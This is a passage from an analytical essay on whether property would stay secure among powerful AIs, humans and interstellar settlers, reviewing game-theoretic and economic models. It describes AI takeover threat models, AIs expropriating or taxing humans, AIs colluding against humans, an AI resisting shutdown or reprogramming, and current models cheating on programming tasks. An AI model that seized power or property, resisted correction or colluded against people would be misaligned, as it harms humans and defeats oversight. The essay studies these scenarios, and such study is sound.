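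The model suits factions inside one country better than it suits states, because factions compete for the same budget and the same laws, while most states don't compete for most of what other states own. The model also omits alliances, which Papazyan leaves for later work. AI systems competing for the same computing power would be more like the factions. But if an AI system could increase its power by copying itself, its costs might not be convex, and then nothing would stop a small lead from growing quickly. In that case the model probably understates the danger of one system taking over.

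### A head start in artificial intelligence

Bostrom's argument for a singleton from a decisive technological lead needs no long series of wars, since the leader could disable every rival before any of them was ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, call the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several would survive the polarity problem. Their simplest model has two AI systems that seek power, and the answer depends on three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and launch an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to prepare a defence, and lag time is how far the rival's development runs behind the leader's. One system takes over if

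attack time < lag time + defence time

A rival that can defend as fast as the leader can attack is still at a disadvantage, because it also has to make up its lag. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3, the leader is almost certain to win, given modest uncertainty about each figure. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3 percent.

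In a second version of the model, both systems weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader would almost always attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. Winning would remove a rival that could later become dangerous, and failing without a penalty would leave the leader little worse off.

A takeover is less likely when there are several rivals, because the leader has to beat all of them and must divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 90 percent chance against each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be 35 percent. A system that doesn't know whether it is the leader has another reason to defend first, since a rival may already be preparing an attack.

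These models can't show that taking would continue for ever, because they allow only two endings: a successful attack disables its victim permanently, or a completed defence works against every later attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein took these assumptions from cybersecurity and admit that they fit conventional war badly. They also leave out bargaining, arguing that a weaker system would gain little by making concessions because the leader could accept them and attack anyway. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, which would favour a world with several powers.

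The argument is strongest for the short period when the rivals are still on Earth and within easy reach of one another. A lead of a few months would matter little against a rival already established around another star, because even an attack at the speed of light would take years to arrive. A single owner could therefore probably emerge in this way only before its rivals spread out.

### Unification through institutions

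Some theorists of international relations expect the taking of resources to end because states will come under a common authority, which need not own much itself. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, draw on these theorists to argue that humanity will probably unify. They define a world system of governance as global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would a voluntary union as closely knit as the European Union. Such a union might fall short of Bostrom's singleton, and it could protect the property of many separate owners.

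Jebari and Adler are mainly interested in human extinction. The "time of perils" is the idea that the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently if humanity survives the next few centuries. A world system of governance could explain the fall, since it would reduce wars and arms races between great powers. Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of thought to argue that such a system is likely.

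Realists hold that states seek security above all because no higher authority protects them. Nuclear weapons convinced some realists that a world without such an authority couldn't last. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Daniel Deudney prefers a federation in which nobody could use such weapons unless several separate authorities agreed.

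Constructivists put more weight on ideas such as honour and status. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states fight for recognition as equals, sometimes at the risk of their own safety. Those denied recognition keep fighting for it, and recognition from someone considered inferior means little, so unequal arrangements eventually break down. He concludes that only a world state could guarantee recognition to everyone, and guesses that one will exist within about 200 years.

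Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war between states is practically impossible. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25 percent of global output in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022.

The three theories partly contradict one another, so they aren't independent reasons to expect the same outcome. If Wendt is right that only a world state can last, the loose union that liberals predict will fail. Fifty years of growing trade is also weak evidence about the next two hundred years.

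John Mearsheimer, a well-known realist, rejects the prediction. He argues that oceans make it too hard for any state to conquer the whole world, and that states will not submit to institutions that powerful rivals use for their own ends. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks make distance less of an obstacle. They say only that liberals dispute the point about institutions. The objection about institutions is the more serious one, because a union by consent depends on the strongest states agreeing to limit their own power.

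Even if the prediction is right, it covers only a fairly short period. Jebari and Adler claim to have strengthened the case that humanity will survive for centuries and perhaps millennia, but they make no such claim about a billion years. They report that Deudney expects a system of mutual control over weapons to be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. Independent settlements on other worlds would remove that condition.

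## The view that owners would respect property without a ruler

Property might be secure among many powers even without a common authority, because anyone who robs one owner alarms all the others. Guive Assadi illustrates this idea with Alaska, which the other 49 states could plunder but don't. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Assadi applies it to a future in which AIs do all the work and humans live off what they own. Assadi proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, hold property and make contracts, so that they too would have something to lose if property became insecure.

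### Why taking from one owner alarms the rest

If some owners are robbed, others may fear they will be next and so work and invest less, because they might not keep the proceeds. So if the AIs robbed the humans, even an AI whose own property was safe would find less to buy.

Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Drivers keep to one side of the road for this reason, whether or not they like one another. Owners likewise don't need to share values, be equally strong or even trade directly to respect one another's property.

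In the interview with Filan, Assadi imagined humans who no longer produce anything and three types of AI, called A, B and C from weakest to strongest. Together the AIs could easily take everything the humans own. But if AI progress continues, A will eventually become as unproductive as the humans, but will still own its savings. If the AIs have established that the productive may rob the unproductive, A will be the next victim, and B will follow. A therefore has a reason to protect the humans' property.

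The fear of being next protects small holdings much better than large ones. In an invented example, the humans own 6 units, A owns 20, and the three types of AI would split the humans' property equally, so A would gain 2 units. If A would otherwise be safe, robbing the humans is a bad bet once it creates more than about a 9 percent chance that A later loses everything. If the humans own 60 units, A would gain 20, and the chance would have to be above 50 percent. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property by earning higher wages and investing them, which would keep the temptation to rob humans small.

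The strongest type of AI may have no successor to fear, but Assadi argued that the weaker AIs might go on strike, or at least demand higher wages, if they saw humans robbed. Filan replied that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy anything worth taking. Also, if small, cheap AIs are best for some jobs, the winners would have to replace the ones they killed. Both agreed that nobody knows how hard it will be to destroy valuable computers in the future.

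Filan also pointed out that designers might eventually find the best possible AI for a given amount of matter, after which no type would become obsolete. Assadi replied that society would still change, so the skills in demand might change too, as they do with fads. Such changes could sustain the fear of obsolescence for centuries, but they are a weak basis for predictions about millions of years. By then, a dominant type of AI might have good reason to think that nothing would ever replace it.

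The more general claim is that secure property can last among many agents if they are uncertain who will be powerful later, and if they either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. Suppose ten agents own 10 units each, and without property rights one of them, nobody knows which, will end up with all 100. The average is 10 units either way, so an agent that cares only about averages has no preference. A cautious agent would prefer secure property. For example, if its satisfaction grows with the square root of its holdings, a one-in-ten chance of 100 units is worth only as much to it as 1 unit for certain. If secure owners would invest enough to raise the total to 150, even an agent that doesn't mind risk would prefer secure property.

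These conditions explain why agents would want property to be secure in general, but any one agent might still gain by being the only thief. Formal models of "we could be next", discussed later, examine when the others' reaction would deter such a theft. Filan worried that a single theft could set off a chain reaction, and suggested for illustration that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of starting one. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one of them starts a chain reaction is 39 percent for 100 AIs and 92 percent for 500. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

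The first condition fails if one AI quickly outgrows the whole world economy, because that AI knows who will be powerful and needs nobody else's work. Assadi accepts that property rights would help little in that case. In the post, Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, at 5 to 10 percent. Assadi told Filan that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement would be roughly 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

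### What war communism shows

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins an economy is war communism, the policy of the new Soviet government between 1918 and 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and banned private trade. According to the figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their population.

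Economic historians also find a collapse on this scale. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimate that national income was nearly a fifth below its 1913 level in 1917 and more than three-fifths below it by 1921, so it more than halved in the four years after the revolution. Farming declined less than industry and transport, but the food available per person fell by more than half. By the end of the civil war, money wages bought about 4 percent of what they had bought before the First World War. This fall is much larger than Assadi's, but workers were by then living largely on barter and old stocks.

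We can't tell from the national figures how much of this was due to expropriation. Up to a third of the fall in national income came before the Bolsheviks had been in power for long, and the rest coincided with civil war, epidemics and famine. Markevich and Harrison count 13 million excess deaths from 1914 to 1923, only one in eight of them on the battlefields of the First World War. Expropriation surely made things worse, since peasants sowed less when they expected the state to seize the surplus.

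War communism also doesn't quite fit Assadi's argument. The Bolsheviks took from the people who ran the farms and factories, so it is evidence about what happens when a government robs producers. The humans in Assadi's future produce nothing, so robbing them would not directly reduce output.

### Peace through trade

A more familiar reason to leave an owner alone is to keep trading with it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein base their proposal to give AIs basic legal rights on this reason. Goldstein also worked on the polarity problem with Kirk-Giannini.

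Under present law, AI systems belong to the companies that make them. If an AI shares 40 percent of its company's goals, the company would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it has a reason to shut the first one down or reprogram it. The AI has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

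A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. Small contracts are easier to enforce. For example, humans might give an AI some computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and Salib and Goldstein argue that future deals together would be worth more than what either side could gain by attacking. AIs would therefore need the rights to make contracts, keep what they earn and sue over injuries, which corporations already have.

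This peace depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage might ensure that they do, even if AIs become better at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either doing research worth 1,000 units or servicing 10 machines. It gives up 100 units of research for each machine it services, so it gains by hiring a human to service a machine for less than 100 units.

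Comparative advantage shows that the AI does better by trading with the human than by leaving the human alone, but it has a third option, which is to take the human's land and energy. If it could use them to run a robot that services two machines in the time a human takes to service one, it might prefer robbery to trade. Peace would then depend on how much the AI would lose by robbing the human.

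Assadi wants a peace that would survive even if human labour became worthless. But that peace has to rely on other owners caring what happens to the humans, because the AIs would no longer lose anything of value that humans produce if they took the humans' property.

### Why a thief might not take everything

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how much an AI would take from humans if it were far more capable than them and indifferent to their welfare. The AI in the model wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson first assumes that humans can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step.

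| The humans' position | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing theft costs them less than tolerating it |
| They can't punish theft, but can move to a rival AI's area | Takes some of the zinc | The AI is patient |
| They can neither punish theft nor leave | Taxes them | The AI is patient |
| They face an AI with only one chance to take | Pays in advance | The AI puts enough value on later delivery |

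In the first case, the AI buys the zinc only if it expects humans to punish a theft. Humans may leave small thefts unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

In the second case, no human government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, some of the humans move their production to a rival that takes less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The local AI limits itself to taking a part if

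δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets now if it takes everything, and s is what it then gets in each later period. T is what it gets in every period if it takes only a part. The AI's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a unit in the next period is worth compared with a unit now. Suppose S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2. By holding back, the AI gives up 4 units now and gains 4 units in every later period, so it holds back if δ is at least 0.5.

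The third case uses the same formula. The humans have nowhere to go, but if they lose everything, they have little reason to produce more, so future thefts yield less. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what the subjects produce. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they can back themselves up and have no natural lifespan.

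But taxation of this kind is still expropriation. With the numbers above, a patient AI takes 60 units over ten periods, while an impatient one takes only 28 because its victims soon produce much less. The humans are better off under the patient AI because they keep part of what they make, but they still lose property in every period. Thompson adds that such an AI might enslave people, though it would feed, educate and care for them if that raised their output. These two cases therefore support a mild version of the view that taking would never stop.

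An AI with only one chance to take can't live off taxes. This might happen if many AIs had shaky claims to the same humans' zinc. The humans then produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay before they produce it, and it will do so if

β ≥ I / E

Here E is the value of the trade to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring the humans, and β is how much it values goods that arrive later. If E is 5 and I is 3, the AI pays in advance when β is at least 0.6. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

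Thompson describes each case as worse for humans than the one before, but in the model's payoffs, humans do as well from advance payment as from ordinary trade. That result looks too optimistic because it assumes that the AI can't force people to work, which fits poorly with Thompson's remarks about slavery.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But all four cases also assume that humans produce something the AI wants. If they produce nothing, the AI has nothing to tax or steal later, so T and s are both zero. The formula then requires δ to be at least 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI, but assumes it would have no use for what humans own. Such an AI might still want their land and energy.

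### Whether the strong could leave the weak out

Thompson's model assumes that rival AIs can't rob one another. Property among the powerful is therefore completely secure, while the weak lose something in every period. Critics of Assadi similarly expect AIs to respect one another's property but not that of humans.

Filan objected that the AIs could draw an obvious line between owners who produce something and owners who don't, and that robbing the second group wouldn't discourage anyone from working. Assadi suggested that, apart from the fear of obsolescence, some AIs might want to work for a while and then retire on their savings, so they too would need property rights that didn't depend on working. Assadi didn't want to rely much on this argument, and Filan noted that people who build AIs to work would prefer ones that never want to retire.

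*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more radical version of the objection. It argues that two AIs could agree not to touch each other's things without also agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. Other AIs wouldn't necessarily see an AI that robbed humans as a thief, just as a farmer's neighbours don't see him as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or to build a new AI together that they both trusted. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. The supplement compares human ownership in such a world to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, where nobody would expect the human residents to obey those laws for long.

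Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate so well. Neural networks are hard to read, even for the AIs that run on them, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Less sophisticated AIs might be unable to inspect the enforcer properly, which would put them in the same position as the humans. Assadi also argues that people fail to trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can. Amazon coordinates far better than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob the seller. However, both, like Alaska, live under a government that punishes robbery.

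Whether AIs would expropriate repeatedly depends largely on whose property they choose not to respect. If they exclude from protection owners who are unproductive or bad at coordination, the standard will rise as AIs improve, and weaker AIs have good reason to fear falling below it. There could then be a new round of expropriation whenever a better type of AI appeared. If they exclude humans simply for being human, no AI will ever be excluded, and the expropriation could happen only once. Assadi asks why AIs would unite against humans when mixed groups of humans and AIs are just as possible, and thinks the division would be more natural if humans had denied rights to all AIs. Copies of human minds running on computers might also blur the division between humans and AIs.

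Assadi's own historical cases suggest that owners can deny one group property rights without making their own less secure. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees took up modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's government expelled them anyway. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and fought harder. But the fear of being next spread only to people who resembled the victims, in this case other Native Americans, while white landowners went on trusting their own titles.

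Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of where it made sense for conquerors to take everything. British settlers killed many of the Tasmanians and removed the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system, and hopes that AIs will join the human property system before such a gap opens. Assadi adds that most conquerors took much less. The British let some Indian royal families keep their lands, and the Mongols taxed the Chinese instead of turning their fields into pasture.

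Filan also noted that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs will treat people the same way. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone's rights either, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. The second difference is real, but it applies only while stronger AIs are still to come.

Even Assadi thinks that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, and expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of humans and AIs, with some people losing their property. But Assadi predicts that nobody would find it worthwhile to take everything from a whole class of owners.

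### Who would own the galaxies

Some people expect today's distribution of property to last even as the economy grows far larger. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out their argument. Once AI does all the work, nobody can get ahead by working or founding a company. Everyone can get equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone's capital grows at the same rate. Someone who starts with a millionth of the world's wealth will still own a millionth when the economy includes other galaxies.

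This distribution of resources would be extremely stable, but the argument for it assumes from the start that property would be secure. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the argument's unstated premises, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they invest sensibly although AIs far outthink them, and that everyone respects private property indefinitely "at unlimited scale".

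Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) rejects the last of these premises. Lermen argues that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it, so owners with great wealth and little power tend to lose it, as the Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish. Many AIs might respect one another's property, but humans wouldn't be parties to their agreements. An AI could also outwit people and get them to sign away their property legally, without force or threats. Even a perfectly enforced ban on expropriation wouldn't prevent that.

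Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in the comments that today's property might survive if AIs keep following the kind of written specification companies now train them on. Such an AI would obey the law and defer to some kind of corporate board. The people in charge during the transition would mostly be rich and want to keep the existing order, and there would be little time to replace it. Another commenter objected that current models still cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed their specifications. Alexander defends this future only as one possibility among many. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls lasting rule by rich owners a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and plenty for everyone.

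Alexander's reply depends on AIs being willing to obey, so it doesn't show that independent powers would respect human claims out of self-interest. Assadi's argument is meant to show this, but it works best for small holdings, and a galaxy is a very large one. The fear of lost investment is also weaker here, since an empty galaxy contains no farms or factories whose owners might stop working. A shareholder on Earth couldn't hold a distant galaxy against AIs that had already settled it, and would own it only as long as they chose to honour the claim.

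## Whether holdings could be defended cheaply

An owner who can't count on others' restraint may still keep a holding by making it too hard to take. Hirshleifer's model of anarchy gives a way to estimate the resources this would take. His examples of anarchy include Chicago's gang wars under Prohibition, claim jumping in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals' fights over harems. No higher authority regulates what the rivals in these cases seize and defend, yet the result can be orderly and lasting.

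### The price of an armed peace

Each agent in the model splits its resources between production and fighting. The contest success function turns the agents' fighting efforts into shares of the total resources, and each agent keeps whatever it produces from its own share.

If two agents devote the same fraction of their holdings to fighting, then, as in the earlier toy calculation, each round raises the ratio between their holdings to the power m, where m is the decisiveness. After two rounds, a 2 to 1 lead shrinks to 1.19 to 1 at m = 0.5 and grows to 4.76 to 1 at m = 1.5.

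If m is below 1, holdings settle down even when one agent fights harder than the other. Suppose the first agent devotes φ times as large a fraction to fighting as the second. The ratio r between their holdings stops changing when

r = (φr)^m, which means r = φ^(m/(1−m))

At m = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so an agent that fights twice as hard ends up with twice as much. At m = 0.8 the exponent is 4, so the same agent ends up with 16 times as much.

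The original holdings don't appear in this formula. Someone who starts with 90 percent of everything and someone who starts with 10 percent end up equal if they fight equally hard. So although low decisiveness makes anarchy stable as a system, it doesn't protect the original division of resources. To keep what they started with, holders need an advantage over attackers, which this formula doesn't include.

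The formula also shows what the fighting costs. Suppose N equal agents each choose the fraction f that will give them the highest income once holdings have settled. An agent that raises f by 1 percent raises its share of all resources by about (m/(1−m)) × (N−1)/N percent, but the amount it has left for production falls by f/(1−f) percent. It stops adding to its forces when the gain equals the loss, which gives

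f = m(N−1)/(N−m)

| Decisiveness m | Share spent on fighting, 2 agents | 10 agents | Very many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 89% | 90% |

More agents waste more on fighting, but the share they spend on it never exceeds m, so adding agents doesn't by itself cause a collapse. Raising m, the decisiveness of fighting, does far more damage. At m = 1, the formula puts the share spent on fighting at 100 percent, so nobody produces anything. Eggert, Itaya and Mino report in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Cooperation* (2008) that Hirshleifer assumed m was below 1 for two agents, which fits this result. Hausken, in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (2006), puts the breaking point in Hirshleifer's model somewhat above 1.

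None of this spending changes who owns what, because equal efforts cancel out. The resulting armed standoff can use up almost half of everything when m = 0.5.

Fighting would use up even more if agents couldn't keep what they produced. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) describes a case in which all output goes into a common pool that the agents fight over. At m = 0.5, the share used up by fighting is again 33 percent for two agents, but 82 percent for ten, and it approaches 100 percent as more agents are added. Each of ten equal agents can expect to keep only a tenth of what it adds to the pool, so it has little reason to add much. Powers with separate territories are closer to Hirshleifer's version, while powers that could all reach the same stores would be closer to Hausken's.

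### When owners can't afford to fight

Hirshleifer's other condition for lasting anarchy is that incomes stay above a viability minimum, such as the food an animal needs to survive. If resources total R, each of N equal agents has an income of

R(1−m)/(N−m)

Suppose R is 100 and each agent needs 10. Without fighting, there would be enough for ten agents. There is enough for eight at m = 0.2, five at m = 0.5, and two at m = 0.8. Any others starve, leave or submit to someone stronger.

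Hirshleifer thought anarchy could give way to amorphy, a formless condition. Amorphy needn't be violent. Fish in the open sea, for example, eat what they find and don't defend territories, because their food moves around so much. Owners of stars could hardly live like this, since a star stays where anyone can find it.

The number of agents matters much less if each one brings its own resources, as settlers of empty stars would. If each brings 20 units and m = 0.5, each agent's income falls from 13.3 units with two agents towards 10 as more arrive, but never below 10. The owner of a whole star would probably have far more than it needed to survive in any case, so the main concern for such owners is decisiveness.

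The derivation compares settled states and leaves out how agents reach them. Eggert and colleagues criticize Hirshleifer's steady state on similar grounds, since it is just the point to which repeated rounds of a one-shot game converge. In their own model, agents plan over an unlimited future and divide their time between building up a common stock and fighting over it. Many outcomes are then possible, and two societies with the same resources, technology and preferences can settle at different levels of fighting, depending on what their members expect of one another. In the simplest of these outcomes, at m = 0.5, two extremely patient agents spend about half their time fighting. If they discount the future as fast as the stock wears out, they spend two-thirds of their time fighting.

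Hirshleifer also treats each rival as a single decision-maker. Hausken found that if the rivals are groups whose members each decide how much to contribute, fighting and production can coexist even when m is well above 1, although the balance becomes easier to upset. Each member would rather leave the fighting to the others, so a group fights less than a single decision-maker with the same interests would.

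### The claim that stars are easy to hold

MacAskill's claim that the first owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely holds only if defence keeps its advantage over attack. In the Forethought essay, he accepts that past defensive advantages, such as those from castles and trench warfare, lasted only until attackers found a way round them. The future might differ because of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has made essentially every discovery it ever will. If defence still has the advantage then, no later weapon can change that.

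MacAskill considers it plausible that holdings in widely settled space could be defended with few resources. The essay imagines sending small craft to the stars, each carrying an AI and tiny robots. These would build an industry from local material, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

The ease of settling new systems helps attackers too. If a few robots can build an industry around an empty star, they may be able to build one in a neglected part of someone else's system. Anything that can cross light years at close to the speed of light is also a weapon. At perfect efficiency, one second of the sun's output would accelerate about 700,000 tonnes to 99 percent of the speed of light. Energy is therefore not much of an obstacle to a power that controls a star, so the case for defence depends on how much more an attacker needs than a defender.

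Suppose 1 unit of defence cancels 5 units of attack. The owner of one star system could then hold off an attacker of equal size with a fifth of the attacker's resources. But it would lose to six such owners attacking together, or to a single owner attacking with the resources of six systems. A 5-to-1 advantage would make owners fairly safe if they were all the same size, but a small owner next to an empire of thousands of stars would need a much larger advantage.

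### Before anyone leaves the solar system

Defence between stars matters only if several powers reach other stars. One power might win on Earth, or later in the solar system, and then settle the galaxy alone. MacAskill expects one country or allied group to become far more powerful than all the others if AI sets off explosive growth, because even a small lead could soon become decisive.

Distance offers little protection within the solar system. Light from the sun reaches Earth in about eight minutes and Neptune in about four hours, so an attacker can see its targets almost as they are now and hit them soon after deciding to. Ćirković, who thinks attacks between stars pose little danger, argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggressive powers could reach their opponents much more easily on Earth.

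The powers would also all depend on the sun, by far the largest source of energy in the solar system. A power could capture much of the sun's output with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Collectors closer to the sun would shade those farther out, so one power could take another's sunlight without touching its equipment. The powers would compete to place collectors ever closer to the sun, stopping only where the collectors became too hot to work.

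Growth may matter more than fighting at this stage. Suppose a swarm doubles in size every year because its energy goes into building more collectors. A power that starts five years early will be 32 times as large as its rival until it runs out of material or room. With that lead, it might have enough energy to destroy the rival's swarm or stop the rival's ships from leaving. But the rival has a strong reason to start quickly, and if it starts only a month later, it will be about 6 percent behind, too small a gap to make conquest easy. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly swarms can grow and how long a power could hide the start of construction, perhaps by passing it off as asteroid mining.

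If two or more powers reach a balance around the sun, they could send out settlers separately. Each new colony would then have the advantage of distance, which its founders lacked.

### Attacks across light years

Light from the launch of an interstellar attack reaches the target before the attacker does. The time between the two arrivals gives the defender some warning if it notices the launch. The table assumes a target 10 light years away.

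| Attacker's speed, compared with light | Travel time | Longest possible warning | Energy per kilogram, in megatons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 90 years | 0.1 |
| 50% | 20 years | 10 years | 3.3 |
| 90% | 11.1 years | 13 months | 28 |
| 99% | 10.1 years | 37 days | 131 |

A defender has decades to prepare for a slow fleet but only weeks for a fast projectile. Each kilogram of the projectile carries more energy than any nuclear weapon ever tested.

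However, a defender can use a projectile's speed against it by putting dust in its path. The collision is as violent as if the dust were moving and the projectile were still. At 99 percent of the speed of light, hitting a gram of dust releases energy equal to about 130 kilotons of TNT, and the defender doesn't have to accelerate the dust. A cloud of debris could therefore destroy projectiles far from anything valuable, but it would have to cover an enormous area.

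Capturing a system is much harder than destroying it, because an attacker that wants to keep the system has to slow down as it arrives. If its rocket exhaust leaves at 5 percent of the speed of light, stopping a tonne of cargo takes about 6 tonnes of fuel from 10 percent of the speed of light, and about 57 tonnes from 20 percent. The exhaust also points towards the defender throughout the braking, so the attacker can hardly arrive unnoticed.

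Lasers are the most serious problem for the defender, because no warning can arrive before the beam does. The beam does spread with distance, so an infrared laser with a mirror 1 kilometre across would make a spot about 230,000 kilometres wide at 10 light years. But if a swarm of these lasers used 1 percent of the sun's output and all pointed at the same spot, the light there would be tens of thousands of times as bright as sunlight on Earth, and thin solar collectors would probably not last long.

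An attacker ten light-years away would have to use a ten-year-old image to aim at where the target would be ten years after firing. A planet is easy to hit because its orbit is predictable. A small collector that keeps making slight, random changes to its orbit is much harder to hit, but a large rigid structure may not be able to move enough to avoid an attack. The most efficient structures might therefore be easy to hit. An owner who avoided building them to stay safe would lose output, even if nobody ever attacked.

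Moving the collectors doesn't protect the swarm as a whole, since a beam aimed near the star will hit some of them wherever they go. If the swarm is as wide as Earth's orbit, the beam's spot covers less than a millionth of it. At ten seconds per spot, the attacker would take about six months to sweep the whole swarm once. The defender could use that time to rebuild, and the attacker wouldn't see any results until twenty years after it started firing. It would have to keep firing blindly or risk its victim recovering and firing back.

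### Whether interstellar war makes sense

Ćirković suspects that "interstellar warfare" is a contradiction in terms. He expects defenders to have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces. The exception is a huge gap in technology, which he thinks is highly unlikely between two groups descended from humanity. Desperate defenders could also destroy everything in their system except the star, leaving nothing to plunder. And even if settlers had claimed 99 percent of the galaxy, an attacker could choose among billions of undefended stars.

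These are reasonable guesses, and Ćirković acknowledges that nobody has made a serious strategic study of the subject. The point about undefended stars is convincing while they last, but in the very long term none would be left. Ćirković suggests that powers would then go after nearby galaxies, but these would fill up too. The threat to destroy everything would deter a raider who wanted finished goods, but it would do less to deter an invader who wanted the star and could rebuild from the wreckage, as MacAskill's settlers could build from raw rock.

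A large gap in technology also seems more likely than Ćirković allows, at least before technological maturity. Two civilisations 100 light years apart would learn of each other's discoveries a century late, if they shared them at all. During rapid progress, the gap in their technology could be enormous.

Ćirković has a stronger case against the galaxy-destroying weapons in Torres's argument. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, more than converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release. It would also take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the victims plenty of time to respond.

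This calculation doesn't rule out a chain reaction, which an attacker would only have to trigger. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, some event might create a bubble of lower-energy space that expands at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Distance would delay the destruction but not prevent it. Ćirković considers it pure speculation whether our universe is unstable in this way. Vacuum decay would leave a thief with nothing, but an agent that could cause it might use the threat to demand territory. The threat would be believable mainly if the agent cared little about its own survival.

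Attackers might also send messages instead of ships. Ćirković expects that religious or political fanatics would find it easier to spread their ideas by radio or self-copying software than by war, and that defences would improve as they have against computer viruses. But sending a message might also take fewer resources than any other way of stealing a star system. A message travels at the speed of light, needs no fuel to slow down, and could capture the system's computers intact. An owner could refuse to run outside programs, or even to read anything complicated, but it would then lose much of its trade, because information is the only thing that takes few resources to send between stars.

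### How quickly a new owner becomes safe

A colony is easiest to take just after it is founded. Suppose two ships race to a star 1,000 light years away, one at 99 percent of the speed of light and the other at 98 percent. The faster ship arrives about ten years earlier. If its industry doubles every year, it will have grown more than a thousandfold by the time the second ship arrives, so the second would need to bring over a thousand times as much equipment as the first to match it. If industry doubles every ten years, the second ship would need to bring only about twice as much, and arriving first would give little protection.

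Distance has mixed effects on an established owner's security. A target ten times as far away can get ten times as much warning. But within a few hundred light years, a weapon with ten times the range can reach about a thousand times as many stars, so long-range weapons could expose each owner to far more potential enemies. Those enemies would still find it hard to attack together, since even agreeing on a date could take centuries.

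### Whether cheap defence is enough to deter attack

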